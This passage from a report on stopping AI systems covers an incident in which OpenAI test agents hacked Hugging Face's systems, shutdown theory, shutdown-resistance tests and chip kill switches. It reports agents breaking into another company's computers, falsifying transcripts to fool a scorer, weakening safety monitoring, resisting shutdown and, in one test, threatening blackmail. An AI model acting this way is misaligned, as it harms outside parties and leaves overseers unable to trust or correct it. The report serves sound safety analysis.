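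The agents had also left plain evidence of the attack in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works. One wrote that it was attacking an outside company and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Others called the attack unethical and refused to join. OpenAI already used software to monitor chains of thought in many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests.

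Such evidence may not always be reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated to try to fool the scorer. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use.

### What Hugging Face could stop

Hugging Face detected the break-in with AI software that looks for patterns in security alerts. The company then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. This shut the agents out of its systems, but they were running on OpenAI's computers, which Hugging Face did not control.

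Hugging Face also did not know whom to ask to shut the agents down. On 16 July it wrote that the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Even the emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a week later, would not have helped until someone had identified OpenAI.

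Commercial safeguards also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an emergency.

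It is unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face stopped. OpenAI (2026) credited the company with detecting and stopping the activity on its systems. But the break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face dated its detection to the following week. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on the Sunday, but could not establish why. The attack may therefore have been shrinking before Hugging Face responded.

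OpenAI controlled the agents' computers but still needed time to find everything it had to stop. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. Stopping an agent also did not delete what it had stored. On 19 July, for example, agents running a different model used material from the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to the software store.

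### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring software that examines agents' reasoning and actions. The software is compulsory for training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software finding something worrying.

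The most serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

Under the rule, staff must now have a good reason to let the tests continue, whereas in June the tests continued unless someone saw a good reason to stop them. A pause within an hour of detection would probably have been fast enough in July, because the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to controlling several clusters. They had also been discussing ways to cheat for more than two days before that.

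OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But during its investigation the company made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so they may do worse on unfamiliar kinds. An earlier warning would not have been enough, because staff let the test continue after the June alert, two weeks before the break-in. The duty to pause is therefore probably the more important change.

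Outside researchers have not confirmed OpenAI's claim. OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues describe a slightly wider scope, starting on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed were from 7 July or later. They did not assess OpenAI's response or its planned improvements, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and training data. It had documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving at major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

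The rule also depends on the monitoring staying intact, and in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A rule that requires a pause whenever staff are unsure will stop some harmless work. How often a pause stops harmless work depends on the monitor's accuracy and on how rare dangerous behaviour is. Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents, 20 of them dangerous, and its monitor flags all 20 along with one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. There will be about 20 false alarms, so about half the alarms will be true. If only one agent is dangerous, the same monitor will still produce about 20 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 21 will be true.

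Even then, a pause is worthwhile if it causes a loss smaller than about 5% of the harm it would prevent. Pausing one agent in a test easily meets that condition. Keeping staff alert is harder. At half an hour each, 21 alarms take more than ten hours to check, and people who have dismissed 20 of them may dismiss the next one too quickly, much as pilots come to disregard the go-around rule. OpenAI limits this risk by paging staff only for its most serious alerts.

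How much a switch stops also matters. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a tool that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a customer's entire account, according to Axios. Stopping one agent at a time would have achieved little in July, because hundreds of others could read its messages and continue its work. Staff would have had to pause the whole test, interrupting thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong.

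Pauses on that scale are a heavy burden on the developer. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped one important kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring alone uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. But OpenAI bore most of this burden, and its customers kept their service. The same half-hour rule would be harder to justify for an AI system that hospitals were using to treat patients.

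A company can reduce false alarms by making its monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more real attacks. Misses were already common when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results do not show how often the monitor misses attacks in ordinary use. Still, a rule about responding to alarms cannot help with attacks that the monitor misses.

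### What reviewers found at other laboratories

Outside reviewers have found little evidence that other developers are better prepared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 companies' published safety policies, concluded that measures against loss of control "remain vastly underdeveloped". Most companies described research they hoped to do instead of steps they would take. They also scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's agents had organised themselves in a way the company had not planned for.

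The same review found that companies often set their limits in words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Staff responding to an alarm at night would have to decide what those words meant. OpenAI's rule at least gives its staff a deadline and a default, but they still have to judge whether an alarm is false.

In late 2025, *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group, found no public plan for controlling a misbehaving model at several of the companies it compared. Another company told the reviewers that it had emergency controls but had not published a formal plan. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave no company more than a C- in the category that includes preventing loss of control, and its panel called existing efforts "entirely inadequate". The panel also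 objected to relying on monitoring, because "detection is not prevention".

These reviews rely heavily on what companies publish or choose to disclose, so some companies may have better plans than their grades suggest. A written plan is also weak evidence of readiness. In June, OpenAI had an incident response plan, a working alert and staff on call, but its agents kept running for another three weeks.

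## AI systems with a reason to avoid being switched off

OpenAI's agents kept running in July 2026 mainly because staff did not stop them. A future agent might also resist being stopped, which no train or reactor can do. An AI system that plans ahead compares possible actions by how well each serves its goal, and it can do nothing more for that goal once it is off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If the system can foresee a shutdown and prevent it, preventing it scores higher than allowing it, even if the system has no fear of death.

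Some AI systems cannot resist being switched off. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. It has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it, so whether it stops depends only on people. The problem arises with systems that have this information and can interfere with the switch, such as agents that understand their situation and can use computers.

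Researchers have tried to show how widely the argument applies by counting possible goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider a trained system that can shut down or carry on in an unfamiliar situation. They start with any scoring rule under which shutting down is best, then swap the score for being off with the score for a state the system could return to repeatedly. Under the new rule, carrying on is best, provided the system values the future nearly as much as the present. With nine such states to swap, shutting down is best under only about one rule in ten.

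The count matters only if training is equally likely to produce each of these rules. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds that implausible, because systems apply what they learned in familiar situations to new ones. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, and it may obey an unfamiliar shutdown request for the same reason. A system may also have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the advantage of staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to an earlier version of the count, that knowing what most conceivable goals would favour is little help in predicting what one particular system will do. Developers have a reason to look for the problem, but they cannot tell from the argument how likely it is.

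### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would do better by leaving its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

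Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, and the person judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only if it is good. Waiting is then the best option, worth 0.9 × 10, or 9 on average.

Waiting is the best choice because the person's decision carries information about the action. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would yield only half of 7. A perfect judge presses the switch only when the action is bad, so a robot that serves the person loses nothing by allowing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a judge, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however confident the robot is.

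People make mistakes, though. Suppose the person decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

9 × (1 − *e*) − 2 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. With a less reliable overseer, the robot calculates that it would serve the person better by bypassing the off switch.

The limit depends heavily on the robot's confidence. The table keeps the same payoffs and changes only the probability that the action is good.

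| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Waiting is best if the person errs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% of cases |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% of cases |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of cases |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% of cases |

A very confident system will accept correction only from a nearly perfect overseer. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible. It is dangerous when the system is overconfident. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −20, and switching the robot off 0. The robot puts the chance that its action is good at 99% when it is really 90%, and the person overseeing it errs in 5% of cases. The robot calculates an expected value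 of 9.7 for acting and about 9.4 for waiting for the person to decide, so it acts. The true values are 7 and 8.45, so it should have waited.

Designers cannot solve this by making a system as unsure as possible, because it would keep asking for help and do little useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of options the system has, and they want its uncertainty to match the evidence. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model and reaches the compatible result that a robot without uncertainty will disable its switch when people are not fully rational.

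### When uncertainty is not enough

The game assumes that the designers have described the system's uncertainty correctly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors can remove the incentive to obey. If the programmers in the example forget to include the bad outcome, the robot is certain that the action is worth 10 and gains nothing by asking. An off switch is meant to protect against such mistakes, so it should not depend on programmers avoiding them.

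*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an imagined system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its designers expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The system is unsure what satisfies people, so it tests whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging, because it is uncertain about how to reach its goal but not about the goal itself.

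A system with the correct goal and a rational overseer may still avoid shutdown if it has information the overseer lacks. Suppose the system has found out that its action is safe, but the overseer cannot see this and will press the switch to be careful. Waiting is then worth 0 and acting is worth 10. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that hidden information can make a system avoid shutdown, and that some obvious remedies make the problem worse. This situation is likely to be common, since an agent may read thousands of files that its overseer never opens.

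### Learning from interruptions

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing for that trip. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in. Another robot might learn to disable its off button by the same process.

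Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour and keep it out of what the robot learns about the task. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Some common methods already meet this standard. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow. An interruption does not change that assumption, so the estimate still settles on the right value. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action taken next, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change corrects this.

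The proof for these methods assumes a finite number of situations, all of which the system can reach from one another and keep exploring forever. It also requires the button to fail some of the time at first, because a button that always worked could keep the system from exploring enough. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, a press has no effect about 14% of the time after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million. Designers can choose much smaller failure rates, but the proof does not allow zero, and a built-in failure rate would be unacceptable in a factory emergency stop.

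The result also covers only the bias that comes from experiencing interruptions. A modern language model has been trained on text about off switches before anyone interrupts it, and it may be able to work out how a shutdown would affect its task. Safe interruptibility does not protect against that kind of planning.

### Corrigibility and the price of a shutdown

Soares and colleagues asked for more than a system that does not learn to resist being switched off. They call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair a broken off switch, or at least report it, and make sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too. Collingridge used "corrigible" for technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, but Soares and colleagues use it to describe how the system itself behaves.

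The obvious approach is to reward the system for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward is hard to set. Suppose the system expects 100 points from its ordinary work, and someone has a 20% chance of pressing the button. If shutting down earns 50 points, the system averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50, or 90. It would do better to use a trick that loses it 5 points but ensures nobody presses the button, because it would then get 95.

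If a system expects a reward of 100 for continuing to run and 150 for shutting down, it does best when someone presses the off button. If it can't press the button itself, it might do harm on purpose so that people press it. Only a shutdown reward of exactly 100 removes both this incentive and the incentive to prevent shutdown, and the right figure changes whenever the system's prospects change. Even with the right figure, the system has no reason to repair the button, though it also has no reason to interfere with it.

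Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception and tampering, because a capable system would look for forms of deception that the penalties did not cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They want a system with no incentive to resist shutdown, but they do not find a design that meets all their conditions.

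### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley proved three theorems that show why such a design is hard to find. They apply to any system that meets certain conditions, most of which look harmless. One condition is that a system that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that the system thinks at least one step ahead.

- The first theorem states that a system will try to prevent a press of the button if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed. If it prefers the other outcome, it will try to cause a press.
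- The second shows that a system with enough preferences to be useful will usually prefer one of these outcomes.
- The third shows that a system willing to wait for larger rewards will sometimes sacrifice progress now to control the button later. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice.

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with a system that discovers facts. It can find between zero and five facts in a short run or a long run, and for runs of the same length it prefers more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the system can be indifferent in at most six, so it has a preference in at least 30. Tampering with the button could help satisfy those preferences.

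The theorems also narrow the search for a solution, since a safe system must violate at least one of their conditions. Several are hard to give up. A system that could not think one step ahead would be of little use. Developers could train a system to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could be sure the dislike was strong enough and covered every kind of tampering.

He has therefore explored dropping the condition that the system can compare every pair of outcomes, which people often cannot do. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn after one of them offers slightly higher pay, which means they were not simply indifferent. A system that cannot rank short runs against long ones in this way could prefer more facts among runs of the same length and still have no reason to change how long it runs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences,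 and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what people want.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others have trained small agents in this way to collect coins in simple grid worlds. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, and chose between lengths almost at random. Thorstad objects that this random choice makes them less useful. If an agent can extend a game from two steps to five, it will choose the short game about half the time, even if the long one offers far more coins.

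Thorstad also disputes what the first theorem shows about a real emergency, because the theorem describes a system's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement, but may drop it when told to. Similarly, a shutdown request gives an AI system new evidence that carrying on could be harmful, and a system that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

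This is a good reply, but like the off-switch game, it assumes that the system cares about what people want and treats their requests as evidence. Thornley expects that to be hard to ensure. Thorstad answers that sometimes ignoring people's wishes is very different from causing human extinction after an emphatic warning. That is fair, and extinction is the case he set out to examine. But an off switch also has to work for smaller harms, such as an agent breaking into another company's computers, and a system with much less disregard for people might ignore a request in those cases.

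### A system whose main goal is to be off

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers giving an AI system the main goal of switching itself off and a second goal of doing useful work. Developers would put the off switch just out of the system's reach. The system would do the work if it was too weak to reach the switch, but if it had dangerous abilities, it would use them to shut itself down. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson had proposed a similar idea earlier.

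The system would run inside two barriers, with the off switch between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to get past it, and the outer one is as strong as the developers can make it. For example, developers worried about unrestricted internet access can set up a public web page that shuts the system down as soon as it visits. This avoids two of the most common reasons other off switches fail, which are that nobody notices the danger or that nobody is willing to give up a profitable system.

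Conitzer lists many objections himself. The system might choose a destructive way to shut down, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. After a shutdown, developers might move the switch further out of reach and try again. People might also come to depend on a system that works for years before it finds its switch and shuts down.

He sketches a proof that the method would prevent dangerous systems, but it needs four strong assumptions:

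- Every dangerous level of ability lies above some lower level that is enough to reach the switch.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before building a stronger one.
- That system does switch itself off immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

The last assumption may be the least realistic, because a competitor could carry on. Conitzer offers the idea only as an addition to other safeguards. It could still help if some assumptions fail, but a badly specified shutdown goal could create the incentive to misbehave that Soares and colleagues warned about.

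### What shutdown tests have found

Some AI models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests. In the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three of the most capable models kept working in most runs. Explicitly telling the models to allow the shutdown almost eliminated this behaviour in two of them, but was much less effective with the third, Grok 4.

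Thorstad thinks such results are weak evidence about disasters. The study used one kind of task, in which continuing did no serious harm, and the models had conflicting instructions to finish the work and to stop. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three models stopped resisting when given clearer instructions. In another well-known test, a Claude model threatened to blackmail a supervisor who planned to shut it down, but the testers had invented the whole situation.

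Models have failed to comply with shutdown requests much less often in tests based on ordinary work. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into records of programming work and collected 63,000 responses from seven models. The models could check whether a request really came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two sets of standard test tasks, and in 1.4% of cases on records of real developers' work. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed to comply in at most 0.3% of cases on all three.

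When the models had no way to check a request to stop, they usually ignored it more often on the standard tasks. On one set, the rate rose from 0% to 23% for Fable 5 and from about 12% to 48% for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. This partly supports the critics, since a model may have good reason to doubt an unsigned message. But if a model obeys every request to stop, anyone who can get a message to it can stop it. Each model also received 32 forged requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had ignored only 4% of the ordinary unsigned requests, stopped for 26 of the forgeries, and Qwen stopped for none.

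In the records of real developers' work, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so confusion does not explain every failure. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. An operator in an emergency may write a hurried or unclear instruction, so a stop command that works only when carefully worded is unreliable.

Biyani and colleagues point out that their method would miss a more serious kind of resistance, because a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The tests also cover only goals given to the models as part of a task, and a model might resist shutdown more strongly to protect a goal it had picked up in training.

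Even a low failure rate matters when a company runs many agents. If 1.4% of 20,000 agents ignored a request to stop, 280 would keep running.

### The model and the software that acts for it

A company can stop those 280 agents without their cooperation, because a model only writes commands. An ordinary program carries out each command, such as deleting a file, and sends the result back to the model, which then writes the next command. If the program stops carrying out commands, the agent can do nothing more, whatever the model writes.

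On the standard tasks in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, the researchers' software carried out none of the models' commands, so a model's refusal to stop had no effect. Replying "terminate" did not end the process either, since other software would still have had to do that. Such tests measure whether a model agrees to stop, which is a separate question from whether its operator can stop it.

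*Human Control* (2023) defines the shutdown problem mathematically, separating the system's decision after it receives an instruction from whether the system, along with any systems it has created, is actually off. Orseau and Armstrong's override acts on the robot directly, without waiting for it to choose to stop.

An operator can cancel an agent's passwords, cut its connection, set the software to refuse a single command or stop calling the model, or shut down the server the agent runs on. Perez wants the law to require a working stop at every place where an agent can be halted, which makes sense because any one of them may fail or act too late.

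Stopping an AI agent depends on keeping the controls out of its reach. An agent with administrator access to the machine that runs its software might be able to change that software. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026. An agent could also start programs on other machines or persuade an employee to restore its access. The stop controls should therefore run on separate machines, under accounts the agent cannot use, and the operator has to control every computer running the model.

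## Copied models, AI chips and data centres

A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. The developer of an open-weight model cannot disable the copies that other people have downloaded.

Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. That figure includes repeat downloads by the same people and by automated systems, so there are far fewer separate copies, but nobody knows how many or who has them.

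Open-weight models are also close behind the best hosted ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average, and the gap was still a matter of months in late 2026. This limits what a government gains by switching off a hosted model. If the model is dangerous because it is good at hacking, for example, a shutdown keeps that ability from attackers only until an open-weight model catches up.

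### Recalling a model after its release

In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released an open-weight model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later, because the team had forgotten to run a required test for offensive output. Other people had already downloaded the model and soon posted copies. A dangerous model could spread the same way.

A recall would still do some good. Websites could remove the files, which would put off casual users, and cloud companies could stop offering the model as a service. The largest open-weight models need several expensive data-centre chips, so many people rent the computing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor, check or restrict AI while people are using it. Fifteen of them rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially.

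Those ratings depend on cooperation from the company running the model. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and providers can't apply their controls to a copy on a private server. People who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A recall therefore works best on law-abiding users, who were the least likely to do harm.

A model that nobody can recall has advantages too. Hugging Face used one to investigate the July break-in after commercial models blocked its requests. People in Britain, who lost Fable because of an order from Washington, could have kept an open-weight model running on their own computers. Such models give users a fallback, which makes switching off a hosted model less disruptive. A developer has to weigh these benefits against the danger before release, while it still has the only copy.

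### Off switches inside AI chips

Every copy of a model needs a computer to run on, and the most capable models need specialised chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against determined attackers. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips had the licensing mechanism.

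Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out how a chip of this kind might resist tampering. Sending it an "off" command would not be reliable, because a smuggler could keep it in a shielded building with no internet connection. The design works instead like the handle that a train driver has to keep holding, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission:

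1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a new random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret digital key and sends back the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which shrinks as the chip works.

When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing an essential function, such as adding numbers or passing data across the chip. The allowance starts at zero whenever someone turns the chip on. Each licence fits only one random number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

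The chip would contain thousands of these blocks, and an attacker would have to disable most or all of them without damaging the circuits around them. An attacker with a 99% chance of disabling each block would have only about a one in 23,000 chance of disabling 1,000 of them. The blocks also take up little room. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip.

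That calculation assumes the blocks fail independently, but they may share a weakness, as the generators at Fukushima did. Anyone who stole the authoriser's key could issue licences for every chip that accepts it. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign each licence, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing blocks that use different kinds of cryptography or none. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips, so the authoriser would also need well-protected backups.

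Licences would last for days so that chips could keep running if the connection to the authoriser failed. But a chip with a week's allowance can run for a week after the authoriser decides to stop it. A week's delay is short enough to interrupt a training run that lasts for months, but it would have been far too slow to stop the break-in at Hugging Face.

Existing chips don't have these blocks. Designing and manufacturing chips that do would take years, and the older chips would remain in use. If the amount of AI computing power sold doubled every year, chips without the switch would still provide an eighth of the total three years after the first protected ones went on sale. Petrie has also proposed a version in firmware, a chip's built-in software, which would use security hardware that chips already have. This version would be ready sooner, but a skilled attacker might defeat it by breaking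 a single component.

Running a copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an eighth of the world's AI chips would be more than enough to run copied models. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The design is therefore better at stopping someone from training a new model than from running a copy of an existing one.

Licensing also means that a failure stops the chip instead of leaving it running. A chemical plant's feed valve closes if the power fails, which is usually safe. Stopping a chip when its licence lapses is also safe if the chip is training an experimental model, but it may be dangerous if the chip is helping to run a hospital. Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences, and whoever does would have to know which kind of work a chip is doing.

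### Nvidia's objection and the bills in Congress

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes building off switches into them. Its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company points out that its chips also run in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. It cites as its main precedent the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American plan for encryption that the government could unlock. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and its back door undermined users' confidence.

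Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers who think the US government can disable its chips have a good reason to buy from another company. Chinese regulators had just summoned Nvidia executives over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

Some of Nvidia's points don't apply to Petrie's design, which would not be a secret back door. A law could also cover only data-centre chips and exempt CT scanners. But thousands of separate blocks don't remove the risk of a single point of failure if one organisation issues all the licences. That organisation could disable a vast number of chips, and hostile states would try to break into it.

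Congress has so far preferred tracking chips to disabling them. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes an early proposal by Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist, that would have both tracked chips and kept unlicensed ones from booting up. In a May talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster (2025) called for time-limited licences and international cooperation on licensing.

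The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, goes less far. A House committee approved it in March 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates the government's own costs at about $12 million up to 2031. In June Huizenga (2026), a Republican representative, proposed adding a version to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Exported AI chips would need some means of showing whether anyone had smuggled them, such as inspections, a company's assurances or electronic location checks.

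Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the commerce secretary to require either a kill switch or a location check that needs physical hardware changes. It also does not apply to chips inside the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their work, so it would not help an official stop a dangerous training run there.

Critics still see the bill as a step towards a switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects to a clause in the Senate version about modifying illegally acquired chips. The clause only orders a study of the idea, but that could eventually lead to a requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates from the committee's version that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill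 passes. Huizenga's version has the same timetable.

An electronic location check sends the chip a challenge and times its reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make the reply arrive sooner without moving the chip or copying its secret key.

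The industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the tracking requirements are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown, finds location checks affordable and useful for generating leads about smuggling, but argues that people have paid too little attention to their significant shortcomings.

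The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The House's final version includes the Chip Security Act and two bills to restrict sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). If the final law keeps the limits in Huizenga's text, it will help officials find chips but will not require a way to switch them off.

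### Last resorts against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examined three emergency measures against an AI system that has escaped its developer's control and copied itself to computers around the world. In principle, all three could work quickly without international agreement. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable and that each could cause catastrophic damage.

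The most violent measure is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. The pulse would also hit hospitals and water pumps, but a shielded data centre with its own generators might keep running.

A global internet shutdown would stop copies of the system from spreading or coordinating, but no single government can order one. It would disrupt payments, deliveries and emergency services everywhere. It would also stop the people trying to fix the problem from communicating with each other, as happened on a small scale with the Morris worm in 1988. Copies already on powerful computers could continue to run, and might spread again once the networks came back.

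The remaining option is a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. It would have to enter other people's computers without permission, and its makers would need to be confident they could control it after failing to control the first.

The stopping rule in its basic form assumes that a stop works. If it works only with probability *s*, a government should stop the system when

*p* × *s* × *h* > *c*.

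If an internet shutdown had a one in ten chance of ending the danger, it would be justified only if the harm it could prevent were more than ten times its cost, even if the government was certain of the threat. Shutting down the whole internet would cost so much that only a threat to civilisation could meet that condition.

Officials would also have to know what they were fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind it. Identifying the attacker took more than a week after the real break-in at Hugging Face, although the AI agents responsible had made no great effort to hide from their developer.

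### Preparing to halt AI development

Such poor emergency options are a reason to prepare better ones in advance. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list what governments would need if they decided to halt dangerous AI work. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a serious threat to human survival. They grade 35 measures by how ready the technology is:

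| Readiness | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High, with no technical obstacle | 15 | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, confirming that a chip factory has shut down |
| Medium, needing significant work | 12 | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres, protecting model weights from theft |
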